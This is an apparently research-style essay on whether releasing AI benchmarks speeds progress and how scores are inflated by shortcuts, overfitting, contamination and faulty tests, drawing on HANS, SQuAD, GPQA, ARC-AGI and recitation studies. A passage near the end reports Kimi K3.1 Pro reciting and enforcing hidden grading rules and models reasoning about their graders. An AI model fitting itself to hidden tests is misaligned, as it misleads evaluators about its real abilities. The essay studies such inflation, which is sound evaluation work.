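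The four models they tested, including a small version of BERT, almost always accepted the conclusion, so they were nearly perfect where the shortcuts worked. Where the shortcuts failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI but 0% on pairs like the one about the doctors and the lawyer. Crowdworkers got 77% of the examples right where the shortcuts failed, and linguists got 97% right over the whole test.

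BERT did better than the three older models on two of the shortcuts, but still scored far below chance. McCoy and colleagues suggest that some of its success on MNLI may come from greater sensitivity to word order. That would be a real improvement in reading, though a small one compared with the gain in the MNLI score.

### New questions from the same source

Failure on altered questions might suggest that researchers had overfitted SQuAD by testing one system after another on the same questions. Miller and colleagues checked this by building a new test with the original procedure. They took other articles from the same list of popular Wikipedia pages, as they stood in mid-2016, and had crowdworkers write questions using the original instructions. They then ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new test.

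Scores were only 1.5 F1 points lower on the new test than on the old one, on average, and each extra point on the old test went with about 0.92 extra points on the new one. If researchers had gradually tuned their systems to the old test, newer systems should have had much larger drops, and scores on the new test should have levelled off. Studies of ImageNet and other image tests had likewise found little sign of this kind of overfitting.

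| System | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BERT | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

XLNet beat BiDAF by 17.9 points on the old questions and 15.8 on the new ones, so about 88% of the gain carried over. The two-point difference may not come from overfitting, because people also scored 2.7 points lower on the new questions, the same drop as XLNet's. This suggests that the new set is slightly harder or has more faulty questions.

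The method can detect at least crude cheating. SQuAD also has a public development set, which researchers use to compare versions of their systems. Scores on it closely matched scores on the hidden test set for all but three systems, whose makers had trained them directly on the development set.

Miller and colleagues also made tests from other kinds of text. Systems' average scores were 3.8 points lower than on SQuAD for *New York Times* articles, 14.0 lower for Reddit posts and 17.4 lower for Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by at most 3.0 points. The questions came from the same procedure, so the change of text must explain most of the additional drop in the systems' scores.

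Progress still carried over to the unfamiliar text. XLNet beat BiDAF by 25.5 points on Amazon reviews, more than on Wikipedia. In log-odds, however, the gains were similar, at about 1.2 on Amazon reviews and 1.3 on the new Wikipedia questions. Newer systems' disadvantage on reviews had hardly changed, so the larger gain in points doesn't show that they had become less dependent on Wikipedia's style.

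### How both results can be true

A shortcut that works on nearly all the old questions will also work on nearly all new ones made the same way, so a system that relies on it will show no drop in score.

MNLI's training data contain 392,702 sentence pairs. The first HANS shortcut, accepting any conclusion made from the sentence's words, gives the right answer for 2,158 of them and the wrong answer for only 261. If the test set has similar proportions, a model could get every such exception wrong and lose less than 0.1 points. New MNLI questions from the same procedure would not reveal that a model relies on the shortcut, but HANS would, because half of its pairs are exceptions.

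SQuAD probably works in much the same way. An ordinary Wikipedia paragraph rarely contains two sentences that closely resemble the question, so a system can usually find the answer by looking for the best match. Jia and Liang added a competing match to every paragraph where they could. Their test therefore measures whether systems can do without a clue that SQuAD questions normally provide, whereas Miller and colleagues' test measures whether systems have become too closely adapted to particular questions.

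Nearly all of the progress on SQuAD was real progress in answering crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia, but only about half of the progress up to mid-2017 was real progress in finding the statement that answers a question even when another looks similar.

### What each explanation gains

The best evidence for directed effort comes from SQuAD's first months. The log-odds of the best F1 score rose by about 1.2 between June and November 2016, then by only about 0.7 a year, both up to July 2017 and from then until BERT appeared. One would expect a burst like this just after release if a new test attracts researchers and gives them data to work with. SQuAD provided far more data than MCTest, an earlier set of reading questions written by hand, whose 2,640 questions were too few to train the neural networks of the time.

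The rapid rise in SQuAD scores overstates the benchmark's effect, though, because the baseline was a logistic regression with hand-designed features. Better neural methods already existed, and some of the rise came from trying them on SQuAD for the first time. SQuAD also included 100,000 training examples, so its effect may be a poor guide to the effect of benchmarks that provide only a test.

Choosing hard tasks explains SuperGLUE's low launch scores better than it explains the later progress. Its makers chose tasks that were hard for BERT, but they couldn't select against RoBERTa, T5 or DeBERTa, which didn't exist yet. The tasks also left fairly little room for improvement. BERT with extra training started at 71.5, only 18 points below the human baseline, and Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gaps to be challenging to close. Selection mattered less on GLUE. Its makers avoided some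 older tasks that systems had nearly solved, but they took MNLI and SST-2 from other researchers. Both datasets were built before BERT existed, so the 2018 jump in scores on them came from better models.

Tuning systems to the SQuAD test questions was a minor factor, but fitting was a larger one if it includes learning shortcuts from the training data. McCoy and colleagues showed that changing the training data could reduce the models' reliance on these shortcuts. They added 30,000 HANS-style examples to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained all four models. Most then did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI was essentially unchanged, at 84.4%.

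Some of this improvement was narrow. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the extra training data, BERT handled some of them well but got 0% on one kind of passive sentence. On a separate set of comparisons written by other researchers, the extra training helped a lot with short sentences but only modestly with long ones. BERT could evidently learn more about sentence structure than it had learned from MNLI, but high MNLI scores gave developers little reason to look for what it hadn't learned.

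## Whether scores rise faster after release or on targeted benchmarks

Many language models from 2023 and later are still available, so researchers can test them on benchmarks released after the models. Researchers can also compare benchmarks that developers try to do well on with benchmarks that developers seem to ignore. If releasing a benchmark speeds progress, scores should rise faster after the release than before it, and faster on the benchmarks developers target.

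### Before and after two releases

GPQA Diamond came out on 20 November 2023. Epoch AI launched its benchmarking hub a year later with GPQA Diamond as one of its first two tests, according to its *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). Its staff therefore added the scores of models from 2023 retroactively. The table shows some of the record scores in Epoch AI's results. The log-odds allow for the 25% that a model would get by guessing.

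| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31% | −2.44 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% | −1.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Early November 2023 | 42% | −1.23 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% | −0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% | −0.46 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77% | 0.82 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% | 1.56 |

The log-odds of the best score rose at a rate of 3.0 a year in the five months up to the release of GPT-4 Turbo, which came out two weeks before the benchmark. From then until July 2025, they rose by 1.7 a year. Taken at face value, these rates mean that progress slowed after the benchmark's release.

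The earlier rate is too uncertain to support that conclusion. GPT-4's 31% is six points above guessing, and Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of about two or three points. If GPT-4's true score was 34%, the earlier rate falls to 1.9 a year, and if it was 28%, the rate rises to 4.9. Akhtar and colleagues list a higher score for GPT-4, 38.8%. If that figure belongs to the original version from March 2023, the record rose by only 0.4 a year before the release. So progress could have slowed, stayed the same or sped up fourfold after the release.

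Comparing models of equal general capability avoids having to estimate a trend. If developers worked on GPQA's kind of question after its release, a model from 2024 should score higher on it than an equally capable one from 2023. Four models with GPQA scores were released no later than the day after the benchmark and fall between 117 and 123 on the version of the capability index used for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*: GPT-4 (the June version), GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. They averaged 32% on GPQA Diamond, while nine models from 2024 in the same range averaged 35%. The comparison leaves out Yi-34B, whose score of 15% is so far below guessing that it probably had trouble with the answer format.

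A three-point difference would equal about three months of progress at the later pace, but chance could easily produce it, since the nine newer models ranged from 27% to 41%. The index also includes GPQA Diamond, which would hide part of any real difference. The older models' index scores are also uncertain by several points.

Inflated reporting can't explain much of the rise. Epoch AI compared its own results for eight leading models with the scores their developers had published or endorsed. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison doesn't rule out fitting to the benchmark, because a model trained on similar questions would score higher in both sets of results.

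SimpleBench, a test of common sense released at the end of October 2024, shows a similar pattern. The best score in Epoch AI's data rose from 25% in April 2024 to 42% in September and 62% by June 2025. In log-odds, without a correction for guessing, the score rose by 1.8 per year before the release and 1.1 per year after it. OpenAI's o1-preview and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet both passed 40% before the release, so the earlier rise doesn't depend on one unusual model.

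Backfilling scores for models that predate the benchmark fails on FrontierMath, because nearly all of those models scored between 0% and 2%, too close to the floor to show a trend. It works best on benchmarks that were fairly easy at release, but these have the least room for scores to accelerate later.

### An acceleration across many benchmarks

Scores on many benchmarks started rising faster in 2024. Researchers studying any benchmark released around then could mistake this general acceleration for an effect of the release.

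Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the change in four measures:

- Epoch AI's general capability index.
- The time horizon estimated by METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.
- A mathematics index built from results on individual questions in several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and MATH.
- A similar index for WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

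The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one could have a single bend, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five steepened smoothly, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so they judged each curve on data it hadn't seen. They fitted it to the early results, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated. They also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve did best.

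The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't establish an exact growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have openly tried to improve their models. WeirdML V2, by contrast, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI says recent training has not focused on this set-up. This pattern is consistent with progress speeding up where developers direct their effort, but they might have worked on these kinds of task without any benchmark to aim at.

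WeirdML, released in January 2025, is also a backfilled benchmark. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes running older models on it, as far back as GPT-4 from June 2023. The straight line for V2 gives no sign that progress sped up after WeirdML's release. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a moderate change. And no developer in Ho and colleagues' data had reported a WeirdML score, so the release may have prompted little effort to raise scores on it.

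### Why the timing matters

METR published its time-horizon study in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the trend in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, five months earlier. Publication can't have caused this acceleration unless developers had METR's tasks well in advance.

Progress might still have sped up after publication. In the data Epoch AI used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had a time horizon of 19 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the record holder when METR published, had one of 56 minutes. That is a doubling every 157 days. By late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 289 minutes, which implies a doubling every 115 days after publication. But the plausible range for Opus 4.5 is wide, from 109 to 1,225 minutes. If the comparison instead ends five days earlier with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, the doubling time after publication is 175 days, which would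 be a slowdown.

Growth in the capability index sped up earlier, in April 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores and found that the scores rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change, and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates. The first reasoning model on the list, o1-preview, appeared in September 2024, which seems too late to explain the change.

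The method may explain the difference, because two connected lines can't show a sudden jump and instead represent it as an earlier bend. Suppose reasoning models raised the index by 3 points at once in September 2024, and the index then grew 7 points a year faster than before. The new line, extended backwards, would meet the old one about five months earlier, in April. The estimated bend is therefore compatible with a change that began with reasoning models.

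OSWorld, a test of whether AI systems can use a computer, came out on 11 April 2024, three days after Epoch AI's best estimate of when AI progress sped up. Suppose that a benchmark released that week had a slope of 4 in Ho and colleagues' logistic model and a best score of 10% at release. A year later, the best score would have been 31% at the pace they estimate for the period before April 2024, and 64% at their later pace. In a before-and-after comparison, the difference of about 33 points would look like an effect of the release, even if no developer had heard of the benchmark.

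A poorly matched control would not remove this error. If WeirdML V2 were the control for a mathematics benchmark, the extra acceleration in mathematics would look like an effect of the benchmark's release. An older mathematics benchmark that hadn't saturated would be a better control, though the comparison would also subtract any progress developers made by working on mathematics benchmarks as a group.

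### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, a system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The first version was released in November 2019, on the same day as the largest version of GPT-2. Two people scored 97% and 98% on its private evaluation tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

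Language models made very little progress on ARC-AGI for about five years, even though its puzzles were public the whole time, so publication alone wasn't enough to make scores climb. By March 2026, versions 1 and 2 were both effectively saturated, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the third version had replaced them.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games with no instructions. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the revised *ARC-AGI-3* paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The foundation published those two results in *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

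From launch to September, log-odds on version 3 rose at a rate of about 13 a year. With a slope of 4 and the faster growth rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, general progress would account for only 2.8 a year. It would explain the whole rise only if the slope were about 19. General progress may have accelerated again in 2026, and the logistic formula is unreliable for scores as low as 0.50%. Still, this rise is more likely to reflect a release effect than the one on GPQA Diamond.

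A lot besides publication had changed since 2019. The leading language models in 2019 could barely write a coherent page, whereas the models of 2026 could use tools and carry out long tasks. Developers had been training them for that kind of work, and the training might also help with an unfamiliar game.

The two versions also differed in prize money. The ARC Prize competition started in June 2024, more than four years after version 1 came out. ARC Prize's announcements record a new best score of 39% that month and one above 40% in July. Version 3 had $2 million in prize money from the start, with additional awards during the competition. ARC Prize (2026) says it introduced these milestone prizes, the first worth $37,500, to encourage people to try new ideas. If prizes caused part of the rise in scores, releasing a benchmark without one would have a smaller effect.

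Some of the progress on version 1 seems to have depended more on effort than on scale. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won a paper award in the 2025 competition, has about 7 million parameters, roughly 1/200 as many as the largest GPT-2. It scored about 45%, according to ARC Prize. Another entrant, CompressARC, scored between 20% and 34% without any pretraining. Researchers might have found methods like these sooner if more of them had worked on the puzzles, though the methods may rely on ideas that nobody had in 2019. The same two systems scored only 8% and 4% on version 2, which has harder puzzles.

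Attracting effort didn't guarantee a high score either. In 2025, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries on version 2, and the best scored 24%. General models did much better within months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports scores of roughly 70% for Claude Opus 4.6 and roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their developers had far more computing power than the typical entrant, so these scores aren't a fair comparison of specialised and general methods, but they do suggest that the competition's own entries were not the main reason version 2 saturated.

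Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. The Decoder attributes the saturation of the first two versions largely to harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on version 3 with the foundation's standard harness, and the foundation treats that as the like-for-like figure. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. But extra tools don't always help that much. In May 2026, a system with memory and code execution scored 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

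ARC-AGI-3 includes a hidden set of games, which makes it hard for developers to raise the score by memorising solutions. They can still practise on the 25 public games, which could teach a model to explore unfamiliar settings or just to expect the designers' habits. General training for long tasks may also explain most of the rise in scores. The score history can't separate these possibilities, and a comparison with versions 1 and 2 can't either without results from a similar set of unreleased games.

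### Benchmarks that developers report and ones they don't

Ho and colleagues made the most direct comparison between targeted and untargeted benchmarks. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight AI developers had publicly reported a score on it, and asked whether models looked more capable on these benchmarks than on the others.

Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards. That left nine reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and OSWorld. They compared these with the ten unreported ones that had results from the most models.

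They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group. The two estimates need a common scale, so both fits had to include one shared benchmark, the anchor, with its difficulty and slope fixed. The researchers used each benchmark as the anchor in turn and averaged the results. (They count 20 anchors, although nine and ten make 19.)

Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The paper equates this to a sixth of a year's progress, or two months, which is consistent with the pace of 0.69 units a year after April 2024. At the overall average of 0.55 units a year, it would be about two and a half months.

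Ho and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the difference by randomly splitting the benchmarks into two equal groups 100 times for each anchor and measuring the difference each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. They conclude that their results are not statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores selectively.

That conclusion is correct, but the test could have missed a fairly large effect. If the chance differences followed a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 means the observed difference would have needed to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to reach the usual 5% level. A real three-month advantage could still give results like these. Repeating the analysis with different anchors doesn't help much, because every repetition uses the same 19 benchmarks.

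A more serious problem is that the fit can hide the effect the comparison is meant to detect. Suppose developers' work on a reported benchmark gives every model an extra 0.5 units of skill on it. The fit can reproduce all the scores by treating the benchmark as 0.5 units easier, without changing any model's estimated capability. Using that benchmark as the anchor doesn't reveal the effect either, because it is in both fits and raises both estimates equally. If the extra skill grows steadily over time, the fit can account for most of it with a steeper slope. The comparison is therefore better at detecting extra gains by some models than gains that all models share, and a widely used benchmark could well produce shared gains.

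The labels are also crude. A single report by one developer counts as much as repeated use by all eight, and developers can work towards a benchmark without publishing a score. If some unreported benchmarks were targets, and some reported ones got no special attention, the measured difference would be smaller than the true one.

Selective reporting would have the opposite effect, since it could make models look more capable on the reported benchmarks even if nobody had tried to improve on them.

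The reported benchmarks also tend to be older. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards with a listed release date, the median date is August 2024 for reported ones and February 2025 for unreported ones, so developers had about six months longer to work on the typical reported benchmark. This difference could be part of the mechanism Ho and colleagues wanted to detect, but it also means that the two groups were used to test somewhat different generations of models.

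Work on one benchmark may also raise scores on others. GSO and The Agent Company are in the unreported group, but they test software skills similar to those in SWE-bench Verified, which developers often report. Better training for SWE-bench could raise scores on all three, leaving no difference between the groups. In Epoch AI's comparison of 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different ones. Spillover between benchmarks could produce these correlations, but so could general progress that raises all scores.

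So Ho and colleagues' result counts against a very large advantage for some models on reported benchmarks, but it provides little evidence on whether the benchmarks sped up progress for the field as a whole. Repeating the study with more data could at least narrow the margin of error. The study used 38 benchmarks and 179 models, while Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models for the current index. A better study would also count how many developers report each benchmark and how often, and would compare scores before and after developers first reported it.

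### Public and private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models* is the closest thing to a later replication, but it studies how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match closed ones. It covers nine benchmarks with public data and eight with private data. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long an open model took to reach each one after the first closed model did. For example, DeepSeek R1 passed several thresholds about 4.3 months after o1-preview did.

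The best open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months on its capability index since January 2026, which is in line with the gap on the public benchmarks.

This comparison works like a difference-in-differences. If private and public benchmarks were otherwise alike, open models would have gained about four months more than closed ones from public access to the tasks. The researchers suggest that developers of open models either fail to filter benchmark data out of training or train more for the tests. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that these developers optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. But the comparison measures only the extra gain of open models, so it would show no difference if public tasks helped open and closed models equally.

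The two groups of benchmarks also differ in other ways. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category are private, so open models may be further behind at reasoning. Testers of private benchmarks often run open models through outside companies to keep the tasks secret, and faults in those companies' software can lower the scores. Some closed developers may also have had an advantage on supposedly private tests. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI exposes its tasks to their developers. Each of these factors would make the gap on private benchmarks look larger even if open models gained nothing from public tasks.

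The study also can't show the effect of announcing a benchmark, because developers know that the private benchmarks exist and can train on similar tasks. The two groups differ in whether the tasks themselves are public. Public access makes both contamination and practice on closely similar tasks easier, so the difference in results could reflect real skill at those kinds of task as well as fitting to the benchmark.

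## Whether gains hold on fresh tests of the same ability

Open models' extra gains on public benchmarks could come from real skill or from fitting to those benchmarks, for example by memorising answers. Fresh tests can help tell these apart, since only real skill should carry over to new questions.

### Matching the difficulty

Writing new questions is easier than making them exactly as hard as the old ones. If they are harder, every model's score falls, even if no model had an unfair advantage on the original. Researchers therefore start by repeating the original procedure as closely as they can. Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions for part of TruthfulQA, basing each one on a different question drawn at random from the original. They then compared the two sets with several software tools and revised the new one. For instance, when a plot showed that the original questions were slightly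 more similar to one another than the new ones were, they looked more closely at the words each set used.

Models that predate the benchmark provide the most useful check. They can't have trained for it, so any drop in their scores must come from chance or a difference in difficulty. Researchers can subtract this drop from the one for newer models:

inflation = newer models' drop − older models' drop

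Suppose older models score 40% on the original test and 36% on the fresh one, while a newer model scores 80% and 68%. The older models' drop is 0.17 in log-odds. A test that much harder would lower the newer model's score from 80% to 77%, so the other nine points of its drop are inflation.

A harder test should lower all the scores and leave the ranking much the same. If one model's score falls far more than its rivals' scores, difficulty is a less likely explanation for the drop, though the new questions might happen to cover that model's weaknesses.

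### Image classifiers and Kaggle competitions

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set. This looked at first like overfitting, because researchers had been comparing models on the original images for almost a decade.

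But the models' order hardly changed, and each point gained on an original test came with more than one point on the new one. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the original images, the newest models' scores should have dropped the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Seemingly small choices about which images to include had a large effect on scores. When the researchers chose the photographs whose labels crowdworkers agreed on most, models scored slightly higher than on the original ImageNet test.

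Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, avoids most of the matching problem. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the competition, and a separate part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores for more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors had submitted entries repeatedly.

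These two studies, like the one that built new SQuAD questions, are good evidence that repeated selection on a public test does little harm. They are much less informative about contamination, because Kaggle competitors don't normally see the test answers, and an image classifier from 2019 was trained on a known set of labelled photographs. A language model trained on a crawl of the web may have had the whole test in its training data.

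### Fresh questions for language models

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe GSM1k, a fresh version of the GSM8K set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems and matched them to the originals on how often people solved them, how many steps the problems required and how large the answers were.

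Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Several families of models lost accuracy at almost every size, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, so memorisation probably explains part of the loss. But many models, especially the leading ones, showed little or no drop, and all the models could solve many problems they could not have seen.

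Haimes and colleagues found more inflation on TruthfulQA. They tested 20 models, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. These figures are uncertain because the two sets may not be equally hard. If one set were three points harder, GPT-4's inflation would be about 8 or 14 points, depending on which set it was.

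Other researchers had hidden one wrong option in each TruthfulQA question and asked the same three models to reproduce it. Mistral 7B did so exactly for 15% of questions, GPT-4 for 12% and GPT-3.5 for 10%. The models that reproduced more options had less inflated scores. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that models gain more from a test when they can recite more of it.

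Leading models' scores showed little inflation on school maths, but GPT-4's showed a lot on TruthfulQA. One possible reason is that a strong model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem it has never seen, while answering a question about a common misconception depends more on already knowing the answer, so having seen the question before helps more.

### Small changes to familiar coding tasks

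The most recent evidence on coding agents comes from altered tasks. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks in five languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve had the tasks written from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, so developers' web crawlers could not have collected them from there. Lo and Lo (2026) made *MaxxBench* by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updating the solutions and tests. They reported that many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

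In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models, running the original and altered tasks with the same agent software. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, a drop of 15.8 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score dropped 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%.

With 89 tasks, chance could produce a difference of about 13 points between two unrelated sets. Here each altered task is a version of an original, so the margin due to chance should be smaller, and the drops are probably not just luck.

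It is less clear whether the drops in score show fitting to DeepSWE. An extra requirement gives an agent one more way to fail, so the altered tasks may just be harder. Scores from models that predate DeepSWE would help distinguish these explanations, because those models could not have trained for the original tasks. The comparison covers only two recent models, whose log-odds fell by fairly similar amounts (0.89 for Kimi and 0.63 for DeepSeek). That could mean that both are equally fitted to DeepSWE, or that the changes made the tasks harder for all models.

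An altered task also isn't quite a fresh test. A model that has memorized the original solution may follow it and break the new requirement, and so score lower than it would on an entirely new task. But most of the solution is unchanged, so memorization could also help. The drop in score could therefore overstate or understate what the model would lose on new tasks of the same kind.

### Remembering the grading rules

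There is stronger evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had been exposed to the content of particular tests. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) report that in 23.3% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench, the model described rules that appear only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. A model that had only made a sensible guess at the requirements should have changed its behaviour to fit the new instructions.

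Qin and colleagues found the same difference between the models. When they asked each model to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be mistakes. In one of the clearer cases, K3.1 Pro was correcting a radioactivity measurement. It considered an extra step that seemed physically justified, then left it out because its instructions supposedly forbade it. The task contained no such instruction, but the resulting value was within the range the hidden test accepts.

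K3.1 Pro probably acquired this knowledge recently. It is a post-trained version of K3, which Moonshot released in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The two models share their original pretraining, so the difference must have come from later training. Moonshot might have trained K3.1 Pro on the tests themselves, or on practice tasks closely copied from them. News coverage doesn't seem to include a reply from the company.

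A model can reason about its grader without having seen the grader's code, so mentions of the grader are poor evidence of a leak. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* counts how often models mentioned the grader, the reference solution or how the evaluation was made. K3 did so in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10–14% for the GPT-5.6 models and none for Grok 4.5. Yet K3 was the model that rarely or never stated Terminal-Bench's hidden rules.

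### What reciting a test adds to the score

Qin and colleagues also measured how much of 20 benchmarks four base models could recite word for word, then recalculated the models' scores with every recited item marked wrong:

| Base model | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
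| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It recited nearly all of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions), and 34.6% of the main version of GPQA. MiMo's losses were mostly in code, and it recited 73.8% of HumanEval. The other two models recited very little.

ERNIE's loss of 16.6 points probably overstates its inflation, as its loss on GSM8K does. A rough alternative is to compare its accuracy on the items it recited with its accuracy on the rest. The published percentages are enough to calculate this for three benchmarks:

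| Benchmark | Share recited | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 92.4% | 86.5% |

If ERNIE would have done as well on the recited items without recitation as it did on the others, recitation added nothing to its score on HumanEval, about 1 point on OpenBookQA and about 5 points on GSM8K. These effects are much smaller than the 74 to 96 points it loses on these benchmarks when the recited items count as wrong.

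This calculation could easily make ERNIE look better than it is. The model may have trained on items it failed to recite. If those items leaked too, accuracy on both groups would be inflated and the difference between them would be small. On HumanEval, only six problems are left for comparison. New questions of the same difficulty would be a much better test than either calculation.

Even a word-for-word match does not always mean that a model trained on the matching text. All four models seemed to recite 13–14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other without having trained on it.

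The paper's title says contamination is accelerating, but its evidence only partly supports this. K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules far more often than K3, so the problem did get worse between two versions of one model. The paper makes no similar comparison over time for base models. It tests one from each of four developers, and two of the four show almost no sign of leaks. The results show that recent base models can differ enormously in how much test content they recite, but older ones may have differed just as much.

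### Tests that reject correct solutions

A failed test doesn't always mean a model lacks the ability. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats contamination and errors in the benchmark's answers as separate problems. Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is, while a test that rejects correct solutions makes it look worse.

SWE-bench Verified has both problems. Its 500 tasks come from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A solution must pass unit tests that failed before the original programmer's fix, without breaking tests that already passed. If an issue asked for a clearer error message, and the test accepted only the original programmer's exact wording, a model could write a good message and still fail.

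OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026 and stopped using it. The audit covered 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

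The 59.4% applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI chose because models had failed them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. Epoch AI had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but by September 2026 it rated the benchmark as flawed.

If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025, so faulty tests could account for up to 16 of the 19 points it missed, and inability for as few as 3. Inability probably accounts for more than that, since a faulty test may accept some correct solutions and reject others.

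Faulty tests also make progress look slower than it is. Between GPT-4o in August 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5, the log-odds of the score rose by about 1.7 a year. Correcting only for faulty tests, by treating 84% as the practical maximum, nearly doubles that rate to about 3.1 a year. Correcting for contamination would lower the rate, but the audit's published figures don't show by how much.

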